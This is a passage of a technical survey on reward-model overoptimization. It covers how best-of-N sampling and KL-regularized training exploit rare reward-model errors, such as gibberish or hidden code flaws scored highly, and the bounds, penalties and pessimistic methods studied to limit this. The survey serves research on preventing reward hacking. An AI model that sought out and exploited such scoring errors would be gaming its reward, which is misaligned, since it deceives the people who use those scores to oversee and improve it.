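In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They used both models to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B Chat. The Pythia model's scores for random strings and Starling's scores for Llama's responses looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for random strings had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but it was unclear whether they were light-tailed or heavy-tailed.

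They also searched for texts that Starling overrates. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own responses, but Llama would write it with a probability of only about 10^(−582). A policy that used this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and raise the average score by only 0.026 points. Keeping only the top 1% of ordinary responses gives a divergence of just 4.6 nats and raises the average by 2.7 standard deviations if scores are normally distributed. The KL penalty is therefore very effective against this text. It would be less effective against a policy that spread its probability over many similar texts, because the penalty would then depend on their combined probability under Llama, which is higher than the probability of any one of them.

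Later measurements mostly agree that ordinary responses give light-tailed scores:

- *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined nine distributions of scores from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model on competition mathematics. The distributions were irregular overall, but a normal curve fitted the top 20% of each.
- *BEACON* (2025) found that scores from a Nemotron reward model were roughly normal for both correct and incorrect answers, with a few very low outliers.
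- Aouad and colleagues plotted their gold model's scores for 8,192 responses to each of four prompts. All four distributions were skewed towards low scores, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22.

None of these tests reaches far into the tail, and tail estimates are easy to get wrong. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) examines the tail index, which is positive for power laws, zero for exponential-like tails and negative for tails that end at a fixed point. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a language model's inputs appeared to raise the index of its toxicity scores by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Toxicity scores between 0 and 1 gave indices of 0.9 to 1.2, which suggest very heavy tails. Transforming the scores to remove these limits and raising the threshold lowered the indices to between −0.18 and 0. In another comparison, two models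 appeared to differ at only one of five thresholds.

Zhou considers the findings of Kwa and colleagues consistent with these corrected results because those findings came from raw, unbounded scores. For bounded scores, the question is instead how many responses score just below the upper limit. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates this for each prompt from the gaps between the top scores and the limit of 1.

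### Light tails with dependent errors

If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the true reward should keep rising, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because errors depend on quality. In their example, the true reward V is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high scores then almost always come from responses with V between −1 and 1, so the true reward cannot keep growing. They say it tends to 0 as the score rises, but it tends to 1, because within that range a response with a higher V needs a smaller error to reach the same score.

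Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found a similar dependence in real scores. They used six recent reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often had a larger variance.

Let the scores of correct and incorrect answers be normal, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If μ_c > μ_w and σ_w > σ_c, best-of-N first improves as N grows and then gets worse, until it almost always selects an incorrect answer. The difference in means matters most for small N, and the difference in spread for large N. Yano and colleagues estimate that the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at around

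N = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

This is only a rough guide, because the approximation behind it is inaccurate unless N is very large. In the experiments, accuracy fell as N grew in some settings and rose or levelled off in others.

The same assumptions give an exact result for KL-regularized training. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

exp((μ_c − μ_w)/λ − (σ_w² − σ_c²)/(2λ²)).

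Suppose the means differ by 1, σ_c is 1, σ_w is 1.3, and the reference policy is right half the time. Accuracy rises to 67% at λ = 0.69, returns to 50% at λ = 0.345, and falls towards zero as λ shrinks further. Every distribution here is sub-Gaussian, so the square-root bound still holds, but it limits the rise in the error and does not prevent the true reward from falling.

### What samples of scores leave open

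A language model has a maximum response length, so it can write only finitely many texts. The reward error therefore has a largest value and is technically light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well up to that point. This definition is sensible because the size of the maximum matters more than its existence. If we cap the Pareto distribution at 10,000, the first shift above still adds about 10 points for 0.01 nats.

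The measurements are also of scores, while the theorems depend on the tail of the error. If the true reward is bounded, the score and the error differ by a bounded amount, so light-tailed scores imply light-tailed errors. This covers problems where an answer is either right or wrong. Kwa and colleagues consider it unusual for scores to be light-tailed when errors are heavy-tailed. It seems less unusual if the true reward includes rare disasters. Suppose a reward model gives ordinary scores to code with a hidden flaw, and the damage from such flaws is heavy-tailed. The score is then light-tailed, but the error is heavy-tailed because the true reward is sometimes extremely low. Optimizing the score doesn't particularly favor this code, but it doesn't discourage it either.

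A more basic limit of sampling is that 16,000 responses will probably not include an event with a probability well below 1 in 16,000, but a policy can make much rarer events common. At a KL divergence of 5 nats, it can devote 10% of its responses to texts whose total probability under the reference policy is about 10^(−23), too low for any of them to appear in a feasible sample. A normal curve that fits the observed scores is evidence about the far tail only if the same pattern continues there, and nothing in the way reward models work ensures that it does.

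The tail can also change during training. When Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a policy to exploit a public reward model, the scores of its responses developed a heavier right tail under a KL penalty than under Rényi penalties, and a second reward model's score rose and then fell. The theorem requires heavy tails under the reference policy, which this experiment does not show. But the result matters if developers later use the trained policy as the new reference.

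### Bounded rewards

Mroueh notes that most reward models have no limit on their scores. Developers can impose one by clipping, which replaces every score above a ceiling with the ceiling. This rules out catastrophic Goodhart. If we clip the Pareto distribution at 10, a policy 0.01 nats from the reference policy can raise the mean by at most 0.65, compared with 20 or more without clipping.

In the three-response example, the effect depends on where the ceiling is. The nonsense response C originally scores 5, and the good response B scores 1.

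| Ceiling | Share of C at λ = 0.5 | Mean true reward at λ = 0.5 | Share of C, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | −4.33 | 63.2% |
| 3 | 12.2% | 0.06 | 63.2% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.74 | 0.3% |

A ceiling at the score of the best genuine response almost eliminates the problem, because C can then score no higher than B, and B is far more common. A ceiling of 3 helps at this λ, but C would still become the most likely response at smaller λ. Developers would therefore need to know how high a good response should score on each prompt. If they set the ceiling too low, good and mediocre responses also tie.

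Squashing the scores with a smooth increasing function, such as the logistic function σ(t), also bounds them but creates no ties. This can help KL-regularized training but not best-of-N. *Whether or Where?* (2026) notes that best-of-N selects the same response after any strictly increasing change to the scores. The limit must apply to each response separately. Kwa and colleagues point out that if developers squash only the average score, a policy can collect nearly all of the available reward through rare, enormous errors with almost no KL divergence.

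Bounds on the score and the true reward are not enough to guarantee an improvement. Any quantity that stays within an interval of width w is sub-Gaussian with scale w/2. If the score and the true reward both lie between 0 and R, the error lies between −R and R, so its scale is at most R and the guarantee subtracts R√(2D) from the gain in score. The score has a scale of at most R/2, so it can gain at most half that amount, and the guaranteed gain is never positive. The bounds do limit the harm at small divergences: at D = 0.02, the mean true reward can fall by at most 0.1R, however bad the reward model is.

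A weak KL penalty may allow much larger divergences. With scores between 0 and R, the optimal policy can raise a text's probability by a factor of up to exp(R/λ). *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with rewards between 0 and 1 and a λ of 0.001, which makes this factor exp(1000). The penalty would hardly stop the optimal policy from writing almost any high-scoring text, although a run of 100 steps may not come close to that policy.

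Their reward was a judge model's estimated probability that an answer is correct, calibrated on 1,024 labelled answers. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as with training on the correct answers, and they found no sign that the policy exploited the judge. Although this reward is bounded, it was too high on average on problems that the original model mostly failed, where the judge gave an average probability of 0.28 but only 17% of the answers were correct.

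Bounding the reward also discards information when the stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. If developers clip its profits and losses, it has no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

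## Average error, coverage and choosing among samples

A sample of judged responses small enough to collect may miss the tail of the reward error, but it can be used to estimate the average error, ε². Guarantees based on the average error assume that scores and true rewards lie between 0 and R, that ε² is small, and that coverage is good.

### The coverage coefficient

For a given prompt, the coverage coefficient of a policy π is

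C = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

C is the average factor by which π raises the probability of the responses it generates. It equals 1 if π is the reference policy, and it is infinite if π can generate a response that the reference policy never generates. If π is the reference policy restricted to the best tenth of its responses, each of those becomes ten times as likely, so C = 10.

Averaging over the reference policy instead gives C = E_ref[(π/π_ref)²]. The chi-squared divergence is the mean of (π/π_ref − 1)² under the reference policy, and expanding the square shows that it equals C − 1. (Some papers define it as half this value.) The order-2 Rényi divergence is log C, and the KL divergence is never larger than that. A small C therefore implies a small KL divergence, but the reverse is false, since the Pareto shift in the previous section has a KL divergence of 0.01 nats and a C of about 100.

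The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality connects C to the reward error e:

E_π|e| = E_ref[(π/π_ref)·|e|] ≤ √(E_ref[(π/π_ref)²]·E_ref[e²]) = √(C·ε²).

In the example with three responses, ε² is 0.1. The KL-regularized policy at λ = 0.5 has C = 780, so the bound is 8.83, which equals the actual mean error. For the policy that always gives the good answer, C is 3.3 and the bound is 0.58, although the actual error is zero. The bound is exact when the size of the error is proportional to π/π_ref, so no tighter bound can be derived from C and ε² alone.

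### A limit for every method

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied methods that can only draw responses from the reference policy and see their scores and probabilities. They measured regret against a comparison policy with coverage coefficient C. They proved that, for any such method and any C from 16 up to the largest value possible, some true reward and reward model with average error ε² give a regret of at least ¼·√(C·ε²), however much computation the method uses.

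A simple case shows why. The reference policy's responses fall into ten equally likely groups, and the reward model gives every response the same score. In one group, the good one, the true reward is higher than the score by √(10·ε²), and everywhere else the score is right. The average squared error is then ε², as required. The comparison policy always answers from the good group, so its C is 10. No method can tell which group is good, so any method answers from the good group at most a tenth of the time for at least one choice of that group. Its regret is then at least 0.9·√(10·ε²), or 0.28 for ε = 0.1. This loss comes from good responses that the reward model underrates, since it overrates none.

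### What best-of-N achieves

Best-of-N falls short of this limit. Huang and colleagues proved that its regret is at most of order

R·C/N + √(N·ε²),

ignoring logarithmic factors, provided N is somewhat larger than C.

The term R·C/N accounts for the chance that the N draws contain nothing as good as the comparison policy's responses. The draws can be used to imitate that policy by accepting each one with probability proportional to π/π_ref, which works for responses whose ratio is at most about N. The ratio averages C over the comparison policy's responses, so at most C/N of them have a ratio above N, and missing those lowers the average reward by at most R·C/N. Best-of-N picks a response that scores at least as high as the one this imitation would pick from the same draws.

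The term √(N·ε²) comes from Cauchy–Schwarz. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely, so its own coverage coefficient is at most N. The loss can be this large. Suppose the reward model gives a perfect score of 1 to a group of worthless responses with total probability 1% and is right about everything else. Then ε = 0.1. If no other response gets a perfect score, best-of-10 picks one of these worthless responses about 10% of the time, and best-of-100 does so about 63% of the time.

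The two terms are equal when N is about (R·C/ε)^(2/3), and each is then (R·C·ε²)^(1/3). Huang and colleagues also proved that, for every N, there is a problem whose C is of order 1, up to logarithmic factors, and on which best-of-N's regret is at least of order ε^(2/3). If the reward model's error ε falls by a factor of 1,000, the best possible guarantee improves by the same factor, but the one for best-of-N improves only by a factor of 100.

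Best-of-N does better under uniform coverage, which limits the largest ratio π/π_ref, written C_∞, instead of the average ratio C. Choosing N near C_∞·log(R/ε) then gives a regret of order √(C_∞·ε²), up to a logarithmic factor. When answers are either right or wrong, the natural comparison policy is the reference policy restricted to correct answers. It raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so C_∞ = C and uniform coverage is no stricter than a limit on the average. If 10% of the reference policy's answers are correct, both C_∞ and C are 10.

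### Pessimism at the time of answering

To reach the limit in general, Huang and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a chi-squared one. Their target is the policy that maximizes the mean score minus β(C − 1)/2, where C is now that policy's own coverage coefficient. The solution is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·max{0, (r(x, y) − b)/β},

where b is a cutoff chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Responses that score below b are never used. Above it, the weight grows linearly with the score, whereas the KL-regularized policy weights responses exponentially. The algorithm samples from this policy approximately, without any training:

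1. Draw N responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the cutoff b for which the average of max{0, (r − b)/β} over these responses is 1. Sorting the scores makes this fast.
3. Compute M = (R − b)/β, the largest weight that any response could have.
4. Draw N new responses and go through them in order. Accept each one with probability equal to its weight divided by M, and return the first one accepted.
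5. If none is accepted, return one more draw from the reference policy.

The method is pessimistic because it gives little weight to a high score on a rare response. The table applies the exact formula to the three-response example, where A is mediocre, B is good and C is nonsense that the reward model scores too highly.

| β | A | B | C | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.487 | 0.507 | 0.006 | 0.48 |
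| 0.3 | 0 | 0.983 | 0.017 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.957 | 0.043 | 0.74 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.598 | 0.402 | −1.41 |

At its best, this is about as good as best-of-10 (0.91) and much better than any of the KL-regularized policies shown earlier, but a very small β is still harmful.

The guarantee for the exact policy has a short proof. Let Ĉ be its coverage coefficient and C that of the comparison policy. The reward model underrates the comparison policy by at most √(C·ε²) on average, and overrates the chosen policy by at most √(Ĉ·ε²). The comparison policy's mean score can exceed the chosen policy's by at most β(C − Ĉ)/2, because the chosen policy maximizes the penalized score. The regret is at most the sum of these three amounts. Since ε·√Ĉ − βĈ/2 is never more than ε²/(2β),

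regret ≤ √(C·ε²) + βC/2 + ε²/(2β).

Setting β = ε/√C makes the right side 2√(C·ε²), which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. Huang and colleagues showed that sampling preserves this result, up to a constant, once N exceeds a multiple of (R/β)·log(R/(βε)). With β fixed, increasing N further can still lower the true reward, but not below the level that the bound guarantees.

If R = 1, ε = 0.1 and C = 10, the regret bound, ignoring constants and logarithms, is 0.32 for pessimism and 0.46 for best-of-N at the best N, about 22. At N = 100, the term √(N·ε²) alone equals 1, so the best-of-N bound guarantees nothing.

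The constants matter at these magnitudes, though. The proof above gives 0.63 for the exact pessimistic policy. For best-of-N, 0.46 is only one of two equal terms, and their sum has a minimum of about 0.88, near N = 34. Both guarantees are weak for a reward model whose typical error is a tenth of the reward scale.

The pessimistic bound can guarantee improvement over the reference policy only if the reward model is also quite accurate. If the true reward has standard deviation s under the reference policy, Cauchy–Schwarz limits the comparison policy's advantage over the reference policy to s·√(C − 1). This exceeds the regret bound of 2√(C·ε²) only if the typical reward error, ε, is less than half of s, however good the coverage is.

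### Experiments with pessimism

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), and university-level questions in mathematics and chemistry. They generated about 20,000 responses per question and repeatedly drew smaller samples from them. The table shows the relative change in GSM8K accuracy compared with a single answer from the same language model. Best-of-N used N = 8,192, and pessimism used the best β.

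| Reward model | Mistral 7B, pessimism | Mistral 7B, best-of-N | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 1.4B | +4.2% | −12.1% | +0.9% | −5.6% |
| Gemma, 2B | +25.4% | +22.5% | +5.6% | +4.1% |
| Llama, 3B | +57.3% | +58.3% | +12.0% | +12.1% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | +53.2% | +63.7% | +12.4% | +13.1% |

Pessimism prevented the harm from the weakest reward model but gave up some of the benefit of the strongest. On one question that Huang and colleagues examined closely, ArmoRM scored the best correct answer above every wrong one, so pessimism was unnecessary. The comparison also favours pessimism, because they tuned β but kept N fixed. They report that best-of-N with a well-chosen N performs about as well, which fits the theory, since every answer in these tests was either right or wrong. They expect a larger difference on tasks such as judging whole proofs,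 but have not tested this.

*Best-of-Tails* adjusts its level of pessimism for each prompt to combine the benefits of both methods. It is more pessimistic when many responses score close to the maximum and behaves more like best-of-N when such scores are rare.

Another approach applies pessimism to individual responses. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal vectors on typical responses. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, so they subtracted a multiple of its prediction error from the score. With the OpenAssistant reward model, the GSM8K accuracy of ordinary best-of-N peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at N = 512. With the correction, it peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512.

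However, ignoring the reward model's score and picking the response with the smallest prediction error gave 80.3% at N = 512, so much of the gain seems to come from preferring typical answers. Yu and colleagues' proof that their method beats best-of-N covers only a simplified linear setting, and nothing ensures that the correction is as large as the actual reward error.

### Judging by win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the weakness of best-of-N depends on how one measures quality. Human feedback usually consists of comparisons, so they measure the win rate, the probability that a policy's response is truly better than one from the reference policy, with ties counting as half. They also replace the average error with the pairwise error, which is roughly the share of response pairs from the reference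 policy that the reward model orders wrongly. Like best-of-N, this measure does not change when the scores are rescaled.

By this standard, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Best-of-N still gets worse if N is too large, so Sriraman and Block propose drawing N responses and picking one at random from the N/M highest-scoring. As N grows, no response becomes more than about M times as likely, and the guarantee does not get worse. In the three-response example with M = 10, the result approaches 99% good answers and 1% nonsense, for a mean true reward of 0.94. They also show that the chi-squared method's win-rate regret can be many times larger than this method's, even with the best β.

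The win rate does not measure how bad a losing response is. If the nonsense in the example had a true reward of −5,000 instead of −5, the mean true reward would fall from 0.94 to about −49, but the win rate would stay the same. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a small pairwise error does not ensure a small loss in mean true reward. Their result is better suited to chat, where a bad answer is a minor nuisance, than to tasks where a rare failure has serious consequences.

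### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N draws N responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/λ). A small λ gives ordinary best-of-N, and a large λ gives an almost random choice among the draws. As N grows, the method approaches the KL-regularized policy with the same λ. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, proved that its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most

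log(N / (1 + (N − 1)·exp(−R/λ))).

For N = 100, R = 1 and λ = 0.5, this is 1.9 nats, compared with 3.6 for the bound on ordinary best-of-100.

They also bound the regret relative to the best possible policy. Let p\* be the reference policy's total probability of the truly best responses, and p_r its total probability of the highest-scoring ones. For very large N the regret is at most

√ε_λ·(1/√p_r + 1/√p\*) + λ·log(1/p\*), where ε_λ = λ·log E_ref[exp(e²/λ)].

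ε_λ is close to the average error when λ is large, and rises to the square of the worst-case error as λ approaches zero. The bound for ordinary best-of-N therefore depends on the worst-case error and guarantees nothing if that error is R/2 or more.

The Cauchy–Schwarz argument shows that the average error can replace ε_λ, because the policy that soft best-of-N approaches has a coverage coefficient of at most 1/p_r and the best policy can have one of 1/p\*. The limit on coverage also explains why the harm from best-of-N eventually stops growing with N. Once best-of-N almost always picks the highest-scoring response, more draws change almost nothing. But if that response is rare gibberish, 1/p_r is so large that the error bound is useless.

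Aminian and colleagues ran a small experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model and prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Another language model judged the answers. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large N, and soft selection reduced the fall.

### When more samples must eventually hurt

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, asked when the true reward must fall as N grows. Let u be a response's percentile by score, from 0 to 1, and let g(u) be the mean true reward at that percentile. Best-of-N then has a mean true reward of

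f(N) = ∫₀¹ g(u)·N·u^(N−1) du.

As N grows, the selected response moves towards u = 1. If g has slope g′(1) at u = 1, f(N) is close to g(1) − g′(1)/N for large N. A negative slope means that the highest-scoring responses have lower true quality than those just below them, and f(N) then falls towards g(1). At small N, f(N) depends more on the lower percentiles, and if quality rises with the score there, f(N) shows the familiar rise and fall.

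Khalaf and colleagues also claim, incorrectly, that f has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles and above the 99.9th, and 0 elsewhere. Best-of-N then has a mean true reward of 0.40 at N = 1, 0.61 at N = 3, about 0.05 at N = 45 and 0.99 at N = 5,000. The proof applies a theorem about sign changes to a function that depends on N, but the theorem only covers functions that do not. The claim holds if g changes direction at most once.

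Their method for choosing the stopping point, HedgeTune, takes responses with both a score and a true reward, converts the scores to percentiles, and finds the N at which the derivative of f is zero:

∫₀¹ g(u)·(1 + N·log u)·u^(N−1) du = 0.

If g changes direction more than once, the solution may be a minor peak or even a low point, so plotting f as well is useful. The method also requires true-reward labels at the top percentiles. To decide whether N = 1,000 is too many, someone has to judge responses from roughly the top thousandth. Scoring takes little compute, so developers can score many responses and have people judge mainly those near the top.

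Khalaf and colleagues tested the idea in a gold-and-proxy experiment like that of Gao and colleagues, with 800 prompts and 12,600 responses to each. Where the true reward rose and then fell, they located its peak under best-of-N, and soft best-of-N with a tuned λ reached the same level without the later decline. Some reward models were so poor that the best choice was not to optimize at all.

### One very rare error

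Suppose the reward model gives a perfect score of 1 to one worthless text, which has probability 10^(−12) under the reference policy, and scores every other text correctly. The average error is 10^(−12), but the worst-case error is 1, the largest possible.

Best-of-1,000 draws this text with probability at most 10^(−9), so the expected harm is also at most 10^(−9). The Cauchy–Schwarz bound is √(1,000·10^(−12)), or about 0.00003. A policy that always writes the text has a coverage coefficient of 10^12, so the bound is √(10^12·10^(−12)) = 1. This equals the policy's mean error, because the text has a score of 1 and a true reward of 0.

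The same reward model is therefore almost perfectly safe for choosing the best of 1,000 samples, but useless for an optimizer that can find and repeat the text. The gibberish that a search found in public reward models may reflect an error of this kind.

The probability that a policy writes the bad text depends on the form of the penalty. If every other response scores 0.5, the KL-regularized policy writes the bad text half the time at λ = 0.018. With the chi-squared penalty, the probability is (0.5 + β)/β times 10^(−12), which is only about 5 in 10 billion even at β = 0.001. Developers can also use the chi-squared penalty in training.

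### Coverage of long responses

Coverage coefficients can grow exponentially with response length. Suppose the reference policy chooses between two equally likely options at every token, and a better policy picks one of them 60% of the time. For a single token, C is 0.6²/0.5 + 0.4²/0.5 = 1.04 and the largest ratio is 1.2. If the choices are independent, these become 1.04ⁿ and 1.2ⁿ for a response of n tokens.

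| Tokens | C | C_∞ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 51 | 83 million |
| 1,000 | 10^17 | 10^79 |

A small, consistent change in style can thus make the guarantee useless for a long response. Uniform coverage fails even sooner, and Sriraman and Block consider it unlikely to hold for long responses unless rewards are binary.

But the comparison policy need not change every token. If the reference policy solves a problem 10% of the time, restricting it to its correct solutions gives C = 10, whether they have 50 tokens or 5,000. C is about 9 for a solution with ten steps that each succeed 80% of the time, but about a million for one with twenty steps that each succeed half the time. Coverage is therefore realistic for tasks that the reference policy already solves occasionally, but not for tasks that need a long series of unlikely choices.

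*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) analyses a sampler that uses a verifier's judgements of unfinished responses and can backtrack. Under the paper's assumptions, the sampler's output approximately covers the best policy. The number of samples that best-of-N then needs grows only in proportion to the response length, provided one can evaluate the true reward of the finished responses.

### The cost of verifying the average error

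The bound √(C·ε²) is informative only if it is below R. With R = 1, ε² must be below 1/C, and showing that it is takes on the order of C labelled responses.

Suppose the reward model is off by 1 on a group of responses with total probability 1/C under the reference policy, and is right about all others. Its mean squared error ε² is then 1/C. A sample of n responses from the reference policy contains none from this group with probability (1 − 1/C)^n, or about exp(−n/C). Reducing this to 5% takes about 3C responses. With fewer, a test that passes a perfect reward model will also pass this one more than 5% of the time.

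About 3C responses are also enough if none of them has any error. No squared error exceeds 1, so the average squared error can reach 1/C only if at least a fraction 1/C of responses have some error, and the sample would miss all of those at most 5% of the time. If the sample contains small errors, the number of responses needed is still proportional to C as long as the true ε² is well below 1/C.

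A useful guarantee requires many more labelled responses than a barely informative one. For the pessimistic bound 2√(C·ε²) to be 0.1 with C = 10, ε² must be 0.00025, and showing that it is this small takes about 12,000 labelled responses even if none shows an error. Noise in the labels adds to the measured error. People can remove this bias by judging each response twice, independently, and multiplying the two measured errors instead of squaring one. Developers can spread the labels over many prompts, but the guarantee then holds only on average over prompts.

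For best-of-N, the relevant coefficient is at most N. About 3,000 labelled responses are enough to show that the overrating from best-of-1,000 is below the trivial limit, and about 300,000 are needed to show that it averages at most 0.1. For the policy in the table that slightly changes every one of 1,000 tokens, it would take about 3 × 10^17 labelled responses just to show that the overrating is below the trivial limit.

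## Bounds for policies trained against a reward model

Best-of-N sampling can make a response at most N times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Training changes the model's parameters and has no such limit, so it can make a very rare response the most common one. A guarantee for a trained policy therefore needs something else to limit the harm, such as a more accurate reward model, a stronger penalty or new human judgements.

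### When a small average error is not enough

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, summarized by co-author Lukas (2025), examines what training data would rule out a bad policy. Let D be the distribution of prompts and responses in the reward model's training data. The paper measures the reward model by its mean absolute error under D, as a fraction of the true reward's range, and the policy by its regret, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. D is safe for given limits ε and L if maximizing any reward model with error at most ε produces a policy with regret below L. A single reward model that violates this condition makes D unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it.

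D is safe for a small enough ε if it gives every response some probability. The proof is short for a single prompt and true rewards between 0 and 1. The regret can reach L only if the reward model scores some response at least as high as the best one, even though that response's true reward is at least L lower. The errors on these two responses then add up to at least L, so the mean error is at least L times the probability of the rarest response. D is therefore safe for any ε below that. Lukas and co-authors prove a similar threshold for the general case and show that it is tight up to a factor of √2. But there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens, so the rarest has a probability of at most 10^(−470), and no reward model could be accurate enough to meet this threshold.

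For a realistic ε, many distributions are unsafe. Suppose some policy has regret of at least L, and D assigns a total probability below ε to the responses that policy produces. A reward model that gives those responses the top score and is right about everything else has a mean error below ε, but it makes the bad policy optimal. If at least 1/ε policies with regret of at least L have no responses in common, every possible D is unsafe, because D cannot give each policy's responses a total probability above ε. For ε = 0.001, this holds if a model can answer a harmful request in 1,000 different styles. One of the paper's examples is an answer with a cat emoji in place of every space.

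A KL penalty does not remove the problem. Consider the same worthless response, with probability 10^(−12) under the reference policy, but with a score that can now exceed 1. If all other scores are correct and between 0 and 1, and λ = 0.1, the optimal policy writes this response at least half the time once its score reaches 1 + λ·log(10^12), or about 3.8. This adds only about 10^(−11) to the average error. Lukas and co-authors prove the general version for RLHF: if every prompt has a response with low true reward and a small enough probability under the reference policy, the data from that policy are unsafe. They expect language models to meet this condition, since most possible responses are extremely improbable.

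The result allows the reward model to assign any score. In the example, clipping scores at 1 would limit the probability of the worthless response to about 2 in 100 million, but clipping would not help if λ were much smaller.

Lukas cautions that this is a worst-case analysis and that deep learning often does better. Real reward models do make errors of this kind, such as scoring gibberish above GPT-5's answers.

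### What KL-regularized training gains and loses

With bounded scores and a KL penalty, some guarantee is possible. Monteiro Paes and colleagues first calculate exactly how much the score rises. For the optimal KL-regularized policy π,

gain in score = λ·[KL(π‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π)].

The sum in brackets is called the Jeffreys divergence. The proof takes the logarithm of the optimal policy, which gives r = λ·log(π/π_ref) + λ·log Z, then averages both sides under π and under π_ref and subtracts the second result from the first. In the earlier example with three responses and λ = 1, the two divergences are 0.43 and 0.20, and the mean score rises by 0.63. Unlike the square-root bound, the formula needs no condition on the tails, but it applies to the score, not the true reward.

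For the true reward, they compare training on the reward model with training on the true reward itself, at the same λ. The loss is the covariance, under the reference policy, between r\* and

(exp(r\*/λ)/Z\*)·(1 − exp(e/λ)/E_\*[exp(e/λ)]),

where e is the reward error, Z\* is the normalizing sum for the true reward, and E_\* is the average under the policy trained on the true reward. In the example at λ = 1, training on the true reward would give a mean true reward of 0.54 instead of 0.04. The nonsense response has an error of 10, which multiplies its weight by e^10, or about 22,000. At λ = 0.5, the multiplier is 485 million. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the loss grows exponentially with the error and with 1/λ. This is true of the weights, but the loss itself cannot exceed the range of the true reward.

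They then bound the loss by the square root of the average error, here written ε. If all scores and true rewards lie between −R and R, and the true reward has standard deviation s under the reference policy,

loss ≤ (exp(2R/λ)/λ)·s·ε.

For R = 1, the constant exp(2R/λ)/λ is about 7 at λ = 1 and about 5 billion at λ = 0.1. With λ = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 10^(−9).

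Part of this weakness comes from the proof. Neither policy makes any response more than exp(2R/λ) times as likely as the reference policy does, so each has a coverage coefficient of at most exp(2R/λ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error under each policy is at most exp(R/λ)·ε. If the objective includes the KL penalty, the loss is at most 2·exp(R/λ)·ε. With R = 1 and λ = 0.1, the constant multiplying ε is about 44,000. This is about 100,000 times smaller than the constant in the published bound, but still too large to be useful for any real reward model.

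### Best-of-N against trained policies

The gain formula can also be used to estimate the best achievable trade-off between score and KL divergence before any training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated this limit by drawing 10,000 responses per prompt from the reference policy and weighting each by exp(r/λ). They compared it with best-of-N, DPO and two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The table shows the largest score gain each method achieved across all the training settings tried, within the range of KL divergence that the estimate covers.

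| Method | Safety, 7B model | Summarization, 1B model |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N, N up to 10,000 | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.084 | 0.214 |
| DPO | 1.690 | 0.218 |

The near-perfect result for best-of-N is partly an artifact of estimating the limit from 10,000 samples. The KL divergence in such an estimate cannot exceed log 10,000, or 9.2 nats. As the divergence approaches that value, the estimate puts all its weight on the highest-scoring sample, which best-of-10,000 also selects. The true limit there may be higher, because the samples miss rarer responses with better scores. The agreement is more informative at small divergences, where best-of-N also stayed close to the limit. Underestimating the limit cannot explain the shortfall of the trained policies, because a higher limit would make it larger.

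A policy that falls short of this limit isn't necessarily bad, because the limit applies to the reward model's score, not the true reward. If someone judges the sampled responses, the same weighting can predict the true reward, so developers could compare reward models without training a policy on each.

### Averaging several reward models

Developers sometimes train several reward models and average their scores. Suppose the n reward models are independent draws from some training procedure, and r̄ is the average score that the procedure would give over infinitely many draws. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that, as n grows, the true reward of the policy trained on the ensemble approaches that of a policy trained on r̄, with a difference of order 1/√n. The ensemble therefore approaches the results of training on the true reward if r̄ equals the true reward, and otherwise those of a policy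 that exploits the errors in r̄.

The average error shows the same division. For an ensemble it is, in expectation,

mean of (r̄ − r\*)² + (1/n)·mean of (r₁ − r̄)²,

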